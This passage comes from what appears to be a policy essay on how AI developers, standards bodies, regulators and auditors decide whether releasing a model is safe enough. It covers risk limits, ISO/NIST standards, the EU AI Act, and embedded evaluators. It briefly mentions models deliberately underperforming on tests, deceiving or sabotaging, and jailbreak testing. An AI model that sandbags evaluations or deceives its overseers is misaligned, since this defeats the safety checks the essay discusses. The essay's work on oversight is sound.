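In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a program has run for some time without failing, and there is no other strong evidence about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about even. To expect a billion hours between failures, an engineer would need to observe about a billion hours of operation without a failure, which is the 114,000 years of the aviation limit. They also considered other evidence, such as good development practice and experience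 with similar programs, but thought it fell far short of justifying that expectation.

Aircraft designers reach one in a billion by combining parts. If a plane crashes only when two independent systems fail together, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the designer can come close to the target without testing for a billion hours. M's developer could try the same approach by adding a second safeguard that reviews every conversation that gets past the filters and stops the user before they can act on it. The overall rate would be 1 in 20,000 if attackers got past the filters at most once in 1,000 attempts and past the review at most once in 20. Testing the review would take only about 60 trials without a failure. But the two safeguards may fail together, like the claims in M's safety case, and the review would then reduce the risk far less than multiplying the two rates suggests.

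Aviation is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because its software standards set levels of assurance and don't require an estimate of the probability that the software contains a dangerous error. The billion-hour figure works best for parts that wear out in familiar ways, and a language model attacked by people who learn from one another doesn't fail that way.

An automated red team could make the 60,000 attempts needed for M's limit, but Russell's limit is out of reach. If the catastrophe were extinction and the limit 1 in 100 million a year, the same calculation would require 600 million attempts without a failure. Any substantial change to the model or its filters would also weaken the evidence from earlier attempts, and developers change both every few months. Only an argument from the system's design, like a mathematical proof, could plausibly support a limit that strict.

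### Missing data, false precision and convenient numbers

The strongest objection to numerical limits is that estimates of risk are unreliable, which Koessler and colleagues regard as the limits' main weakness. Airlines have records of millions of flights, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to work out how often a plan leads to a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about who wants to cause harm. A register of near misses and smaller incidents would help, as would a way to share intelligence, but neither will produce a reliable figure for M soon.

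Some experts have supplied estimates instead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm over five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 areas of risk, if present trends continue. Examples of catastrophic harm were a million deaths or losses of $100 billion. Ten per cent over five years is about 2% a year, which is higher than the 1% in Campos and colleagues' example, and a $100 billion loss is 200 times as large as the loss in that example. These estimates are too broad for deciding whether to release a particular model, but they suggest that the AI industry would find it very hard to meet a limit anywhere near those in aviation or nuclear power.

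Numerical estimates can also suggest false precision. A figure like 0.002 looks like a measurement, but one of its three factors came from a discussion among experts. The remedy is to carry the uncertainty through the calculation. If the chance that help leads to catastrophe could be ten times higher or lower than 1 in 10,000, the bound for M's public release runs from 0.0002 to 0.02 a year. Even the favourable end is twice the limit, so a very rough estimate is enough to conclude that the developer has not made its case. For a release to fifty vetted laboratories, with 200 malicious attempts a year, the range runs from 0.000002 to 0.0002. The limit lies inside that range, so a regulator who approved the release because the central estimate was 0.00002 would be relying on precision the estimate doesn't have.

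A developer can also choose numbers that let it pass. M's developer could meet the limit without running new tests by deciding that only 1 success in 200,000 leads to catastrophe, and no outsider could prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require outside assessors who each estimate only one step, so that none of them can control the total. A developer should also have to commit to its estimates of the factors it can't measure before it sees the test results.

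If a limit applies to each scenario separately, a developer can stay under it by splitting one danger into ten scenarios. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, but later replaced this with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. AI regulators would have to do something similar across companies, because ten developers that each keep their risk just below 1 in 10,000 a year could together expose the public to a risk of almost 1 in 1,000 a year.

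Supporters of numerical limits can reasonably reply that every threshold already implies a number. If M's developer declares 3,000 failed attacks sufficient for a worldwide release, it is accepting a bound of 20 successes a year, even if it hasn't calculated that figure. For that to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, it must believe that fewer than 1 success in 200,000 ends in catastrophe. OpenAI defines how bad a severe harm is, but not how likely such harm may be before it must hold a model back. Because nobody has written down the probability it accepts at each release, the public can't object to it.

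The reply shows that developers should state their numbers, but not that a number should settle the decision. Koessler and colleagues don't go that far either. They recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, then rely on those thresholds for most decisions until risk estimates improve. An estimate above the limit could still lead to consequences such as further tests, notice to the board or a regulator, or a veto. Even the favourable estimate for a public release of M is above the limit, which is reason enough to refuse the release until the developer has better evidence. An estimate below the limit deserves less trust, since the developer has a strong incentive to produce one.

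## The case for risk management standards

How much to trust a developer's estimate depends partly on how the developer produced it. An estimate deserves more weight if the team fixed its assumptions in advance and reported to a named executive than if an engineer put it together the night before launch. Supporters of risk management standards argue that an organisation makes dependable decisions when it follows the same sound process every time, and that an outside assessor can check whether it does.

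Standards also apply to far more organisations than frontier safety frameworks do. Thousands of hospitals, banks and government offices have to decide whether to use AI, and few could run a novice trial or hire a red team. A standard gives them a procedure that ordinary managers can follow. A hospital buying software built on M could ask the supplier for a certificate, which is much easier than judging M itself.

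### NIST and ISO/IEC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. In Map, an organisation describes the system's purpose, users and setting, and records how much risk it will tolerate. In Measure, it tests the system and should be able to show that the residual risk is within that tolerance. In Manage, it determines whether development or deployment should go ahead, and makes sure somebody can switch the system off. Govern covers the policies and lines of responsibility for the other three.

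NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, but advises stopping development and deployment of a system that presents catastrophic risks until the organisation can manage them. A 2024 supplement for generative AI lists 12 risks, including easier access to information about biological and chemical weapons. Nobody certifies compliance with the NIST framework, but some laws reward following it. In Texas, a company that finds its own violation of the state's AI law through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the supplement.

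ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, is a standard that assessors can certify. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. M's developer would follow it roughly like this:

1. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
2. Staff write criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. They then assess M's risks and its likely effects on people and society.
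3. They choose controls, compare them with a list of 38 in the standard's annex, and justify any they leave out.
4. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk.
5. Before release, staff document a deployment plan and confirm that M meets the release requirements.
6. Internal auditors and top management review the process, and staff correct what went wrong.

A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of the records. Certificates normally last three years, with a lighter check each year. Amazon Web Services announced that it had been certified in November 2024, and Anthropic did so in January 2025.

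ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance that adapts ISO's general risk management standard to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares it and several related standards with the frameworks of five AI developers. An organisation following ISO/IEC 23894 should consider how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, how to keep its measurements consistent, and how several risks might combine. Developers mostly skip this step and use capability as a proxy for risk. To follow this guidance, M's developer would have had to decide before the trial what a 20-point gain implies about the chance of an attack.

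| Document | Status | Where the deployment decision appears |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance, no certificate | A determination under Manage on whether to proceed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements, with certification | Managers' acceptance of residual risk, then a documented deployment plan |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance, no certificate | The comparison of risks with criteria, and the record of its outcome |

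### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a process like this before high-risk systems can be sold, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Hiring software built on M would count as high-risk, though M itself does not. The software's provider must manage the risks until it judges the residual risk acceptable, document and test the system, provide for human oversight, and run a quality management system. A conformity assessment then checks whether all this meets the law's requirements.

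For most of the uses on the Act's list, including hiring and credit, the provider does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor, known as a notified body, especially if the provider hasn't applied the official standards. AI in medical devices and similar products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, which records its decision to deploy, and adds the CE mark. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

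The Act describes its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one of these standards, authorities presume it has met the corresponding requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard against the law before publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

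The standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies announced a shortcut in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft does well in public consultation, they can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the committee writing the standards warned that the acceleration could undermine consensus. Their worry is reasonable, because consensus is the main difference between a standard and one company's opinion. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of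 EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

The EU then postponed the obligations. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

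The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems and became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for consultation in May, and the European Parliament found that it and the other standards were still under development in October. Providers therefore don't yet have a harmonised standard to follow for managing risks.

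### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

M would fall under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and providers of such models must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission hasn't requested harmonised standards for these models. It relies on a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Signing the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't give providers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

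The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most capable models. Signatories must write a framework that defines risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. Signatories also describe the safeguards each tier would require, estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and justify why their use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable.

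The developer must then apply these criteria with a safety margin, to allow for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards and for later gains in capability. Suppose M's developer sets a tier at a 25-point gain in novices' pass rate. M's measured gain is 20 points, so M stays below the tier with a 4-point margin but reaches it with a 6-point margin. The trial's sampling error is about 17 points either way, which is larger than both margins. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin, so a regulator has grounds to object to 4 points, but the Code doesn't set a number for the developer to meet.

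Under the Code, the developer may proceed if the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, or soon won't be, the developer must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Unlike version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the Code makes release depend on a finding that the risk is acceptable, although the developer makes that finding.

The developer explains its decision in a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The justification for proceeding has three parts:

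- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would stop holding
- an account of how the developer made the decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it

For M, the second part could reuse the limits on jailbreaks and malicious attempts from M's safety case, and add the case of a customer connecting M to laboratory equipment. The report must also give the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, so the Office can see what the model did. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines the justification, and for its most capable models it must normally update the report every six months regardless. The Code sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

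The developer sends the Office the report by the day the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The Office can let a developer that acts in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later if an interim report with the justification arrives on time. The developer doesn't need the Office's agreement before release in either case.

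The Code also divides responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this measure, which it finds most in need of clarification. One group oversees the process, executives own the risks that their work creates, another executive monitors those risks, and auditors or their equivalent provide assurance. In the arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient, the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development, so at M's developer, the person who wants to launch M could not also be in charge of assessing it.

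### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its obligations under the Code and California's law. It is the public summary of a fuller document for the EU. OpenAI names ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as influences.

The document follows the Code's structure closely. OpenAI describes tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It deploys a model only if the residual risk is acceptable with a safety margin, and it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that would change that judgment. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the process for EU purposes.

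The document shows how much discretion the Code leaves a signatory. OpenAI doesn't quantify its safety margin, and its only example is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in its Preparedness Framework. Yet the top two tiers for cyberattacks and biology are worded almost the same as High and Critical in that framework, and OpenAI doesn't explain why capability levels chosen for the larger harms also suit the smaller ones.

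Some of the differences look like gaps. The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory must assess, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and publishes no tiers. The Code waives regular updates to a model report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's exception is easier to meet because it requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed. OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which corresponds to Tier 3, the highest on its scale, but the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI may have addressed some of these gaps in the version of its framework that it gave the AI Office. Outsiders can spot these discrepancies only because the Code provides a common text to compare the framework with, which is an advantage of having a standard.

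### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government links assessments to decisions more closely than the Code does. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has roughly a hundred questions. Some concern risk, such as what is at stake for the people affected and how easily the department could reverse a decision. The others concern mitigation, including consultation, data quality and appeal procedures.

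The tool scores the risk answers as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, the tool takes 15% off that score. The result determines which of four impact levels applies, and each level has its own requirements.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who makes the final decision in each case | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
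| II | 26–50% | Normally one expert | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Normally one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Normally two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a department wants to use M to decide applications for a benefit, and the system's risk score is 58%. If the system earns 79% of the mitigation points, it is at Level III, so a person must make each final decision and the deputy head must approve the system. If it earns 80%, the score falls to about 49% and the system drops to Level II, where M may decide cases alone, without special approval. A rule this mechanical is predictable, and anyone can check the arithmetic because the department must publish its results before the system goes into use. But the department fills in the form itself, and a difference of one percentage point can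 remove the requirement that a person make the final decision.

The score also depends mainly on what kind of decision the department is automating and what procedures it has. A version of M that wrongly rejects 1% of applicants could get the same level as one that wrongly rejects 20%. The directive separately requires testing, but the results don't set the level. This is workable for benefits, where officials can find and reverse mistakes, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

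### A certificate shows that a process exists

The same weakness affects certification. Suppose two developers have identical copies of M and are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001. One accepts the risk if a red team finds no successful attack, so it sells M worldwide. The other accepts it only if the data rule out more than one successful attack a year, so it doesn't release M. Both wrote down their criteria, applied them and had a manager sign the result. A certifier can confirm all of that without judging which developer is right.

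Certification doesn't guarantee that the process works every day. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters on contractors' traffic began after the company announced its certificate. An auditor who samples records can miss a fault like that, and the audit may not have covered those filters.

The Code reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that different methods, baselines and formats make their results hard to compare. It adds that evaluations pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which would include releasing M to fifty vetted laboratories. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office enforces criteria that providers partly define. She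 wants a public taxonomy of their choices, such as what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing. The model report must already include an account of the decision to proceed, but a developer could give one without explaining why it stopped testing after 3,000 attacks.

Defenders of standards can reply that every other kind of safety evidence depends on a working process. M's safety case relied on the claim that the filters in use were the ones the red team tested, and only routine checks can keep that true. Even bad criteria help outsiders if they are written down. If the first developer had to disclose its rule, a critic could work out how much risk the developer tolerates. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require public disclosure, but under the Code a regulator at least sees the rule, so this reply is stronger for the Code.

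### Standards written for narrow systems

Ziosi and colleagues find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, address narrow systems and largely predate frontier AI. This matters because the risk management process starts from a system's intended use. A hospital can describe what its scan-reading software is for, who will use it and how a mistake would affect a patient. M's developer can't do this for a model that will write poetry, run software and answer questions about pathogens. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers must also consider misuse, and that the methods for doing so are still immature.

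The older standards also lack several practices that frontier developers introduced themselves. Ziosi and colleagues compared the two and found that standards rarely include outside testing or early-warning tests that trigger a fuller assessment, and that the general ones don't explicitly address serious incident reporting. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, by which time M would be long obsolete.

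They propose combining the standards' requirements for justified criteria and explicit links to risk with the developers' thresholds and tests. The Code is an early attempt at this. Its chairs recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. That is faster than ISO but still slow for models that change every few months. Some requirements should outlast many models, though, such as setting the criteria before the results come in.

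A future standard could also set rules for evidence, such as requiring a capability trial to be large enough to show whether a model is above or below the trial's threshold. M's trial would not meet this requirement. An assessor could check compliance without deciding how much risk society should accept.

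## The case for independent auditors

An assessor needs the developer's data to check whether M's trial was large enough. Readers can trust the assessor's answer only if the assessor loses nothing by giving an unwelcome one. Supporters of independent auditing think nobody should rely on any of a developer's safety claims until an outsider with enough expertise, access and independence has checked it.

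*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent auditors because publication alone isn't enough. Many of the details that matter are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. An AI auditor would read logs, training records and minutes on behalf of the public, much as an accountant reads a company's private books on behalf of investors. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do much of this work so that the public doesn't depend entirely on governments having the necessary expertise and speed. Audits could also benefit developers by giving hospitals, investors and insurers a better reason to trust their products.

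The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, because testing a model can miss problems elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's contractor traffic, for example, went unfiltered for eleven months. A tester who attacked Claude through the public service during that time would have learned nothing about the contractors' route. Only somebody who could see how traffic moved through the company could have found the problem. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor checks one part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

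### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People use "audit" loosely for three jobs that answer different questions.

| Job | Question | A possible finding about M |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can it do, and do its safeguards hold? | A new red team gets past the filters |
| Reviewing a risk assessment | Does the developer's evidence support its conclusion? | 3,000 failed attacks don't rule out 20 successes a year |
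| Auditing compliance | Did the developer do what its policy, a standard or the law requires? | The filters ran on all traffic, and the right executive approved the release |

M's developer could do well on one of these and badly on another. It could have a spotless compliance record but a trial of only 80 people, or a good trial but no evidence that the filters were running on a given day.

In practice, testing a model and reviewing its developer's evidence overlap. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. Although this was nominally a test, much of it was a review of Anthropic's own measurements. METR ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access but relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff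 member. METR did the work unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

### What each level of assurance and access can support

Two scales published in January 2026 help readers judge how much weight to give an outside check. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade the confidence an audit provides. The claims in the last column are illustrations for M.

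| Level | How the auditors work | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess one system | If the developer's records are right, the hosted version of M resists the attacks tried so far |
| AAL-2 | They see more private information, take fewer statements on trust and look at risks across the company | The developer's security, internal use of M and release decision match its policy |
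| AAL-3 | They take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | The conclusion holds even where the developer's own account is incomplete |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out deception large enough to matter | The developer is not running an undisclosed copy of M without safeguards |

AAL-1 reflects the best current auditing practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so audits can currently catch mistakes and wishful thinking but not determined deception by a company.

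In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three levels of access for testers. The levels combine access to the model with information about it, and they think these levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

| Level | What testers get | When it might suit | A claim it could support |
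|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, meaning that they send queries and read the outputs, with minimal information | A minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk | M can do this, or this jailbreak works |
| AL2 | Grey-box access to some internal data, such as the probabilities M gives to possible next words, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability | We looked hard for this ability and know where our tests were weak |
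| AL3 | White-box access to M's internal workings, including the ability to retrain it, with comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | M probably lacks this ability, even if someone retrains it |

Showing that a model is safe takes much more access than proving it is dangerous, for which one working jailbreak is enough. Suppose a model correctly produces a crucial step in a dangerous task once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has a 99% chance of never seeing that step, while a tester who can read the model's output probabilities may be able to spot it before it ever appears. A tester who can retrain the model can also check whether it was refusing or deliberately doing badly when it seemed unable.

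Time matters as well. Charnock and colleagues found that testers get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI evaluation, raised a related problem in June 2026. If a developer doesn't disclose its filters, outside testers can't tell whether a model is unable to do something or a filter is blocking it. If M answers badly because it lacks the knowledge, the developer can make an inability argument, which would still hold if a thief copied the weights. A bad answer caused by a filter supports only a control argument, because the stolen copy would come without the filter. The developer can fix this with little effort by the standards of this field, by listing its filters and giving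 testers a version without them, which is possible even under black-box access.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's earlier risk assessments. In March, it thought that a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026). METR was more critical of the February risk report, particularly its section on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as METR's updated review anticipated (METR, 2026). This is a good result for outside review, because an expert found a weak argument and the company had to improve it in public.

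For the August 2026 report, METR reviewed the misalignment section in October and the automated research section in November, on very different terms.

| | October, misalignment | November, automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and nothing else | The private version, scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff |
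| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact information that wasn't public |
| What Anthropic did | Made no redactions | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a companion assessment |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the October review as relatively lightweight. After hearing from Anthropic, they made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced better terms for evaluators, so the veto was still in place five days after the announcement.

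The November review drew on a much larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators between 12 August and 29 October and included some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

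METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The disagreement is about whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, which Anthropic's automated research threshold depends on. The public version of the August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), reports that the private version was less certain and put Anthropic's central estimate at just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading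 indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

METR also made its own estimate of progress up to October, using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team settled on roughly double the earlier pace for well-specified tasks, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated a far larger effect on their own work, about 12 times, but faster coding may not speed up research as much because researchers may still wait weeks for a training run.

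As with M, the threshold is within the margin of error. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a result this uncertain would have counted as a crossing. The current policy has no such rule, so Anthropic could report "not yet" based on an estimate that its own experts thought might be wrong. The answer also affects auditing, since crossing this threshold can make a full outside review compulsory, while a company that judges itself to be at 1.97 can still go without one.

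METR's review was useful because it revealed that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public. But most readers can't check METR's reasoning either. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely and list much of the evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

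The company's reason for redacting details is plausible, and it would be a safety reason as well as a commercial one if publishing them would speed up a race. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, so someone else needs to see both the redacted and unredacted versions to judge. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending unredacted audit reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, which would protect the secrets without leaving the company as the only judge of what to redact.

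Anthropic made no redactions when it held a veto but many after giving it up, most likely because METR had seen far more by November. Deeper access makes an auditor's conclusion better informed but also harder for anyone else to verify.

### Assessors inside the companies

Much outside testing used to happen just before release, on the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which assessors cannot learn by questioning the model. Apollo Research therefore wants assessors embedded in AI companies, with access equivalent to an employee's.

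Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. METR can disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material.

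Under Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rule, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets the financial part fairly well because it relies on donations. It also promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture can supply far more people than METR, but it makes money partly by helping businesses adopt AI, and a damning report on a leading model would hurt that business. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

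OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure workspace on its premises, conversations with employees, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for assessors. They also provide for a period of responsible disclosure around publication. OpenAI had asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

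Such a delay is sensible for a jailbreak, because criminals could use a published jailbreak before OpenAI fixed it. The delay is much harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own policy. If M's developer had skipped a required approval, the public would want to know before the launch, and keeping it secret wouldn't make anyone safer.

The work is also narrower than an audit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for its staff to spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This could usefully show that the tests are poor, but it wouldn't show whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released a model.

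Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge, but he is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors and gave them worthwhile questions without being forced to. The six-week pilot seems to be a good start that falls short of the promise.

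### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The critic SE Gyges doesn't think assessors like these can be a meaningful check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough. METR itself disclosed that some of its people "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges points out that accountants generally couldn't audit someone they had lived with or dated.

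Almost everyone who understands frontier models well has worked, studied or lived near the people who build them, so a strict version of this rule would leave few auditors. But auditors with plenty of expertise and access can still fail if they have too little independence. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved Enron's accounts until shortly before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen risked losing both if it upset Enron.

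The United States responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The law:

- barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit
- made the partner in charge of an audit hand over after five years
- took the choice of auditor away from management and gave it to independent directors
- created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them

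Companies still pay their own financial auditors. The oversight board found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected for 2023 and 39% for 2024. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But these failures occurred in a field with detailed rules and a century of practice. Nobody inspects AI evaluators in this way or knows how often they are wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with cooling-off periods and standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient firm.

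They also want to find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this could matter a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the experiment assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution.

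M's developer could pay into a similar pool, and a third party could choose the auditor. The rechecking is harder to copy, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney but no instrument can measure the true chance of an attack with M. Auditors could still repeat the red-teaming, reanalyse the novice trial or confirm that the filters were running.

### New York City's hiring audits

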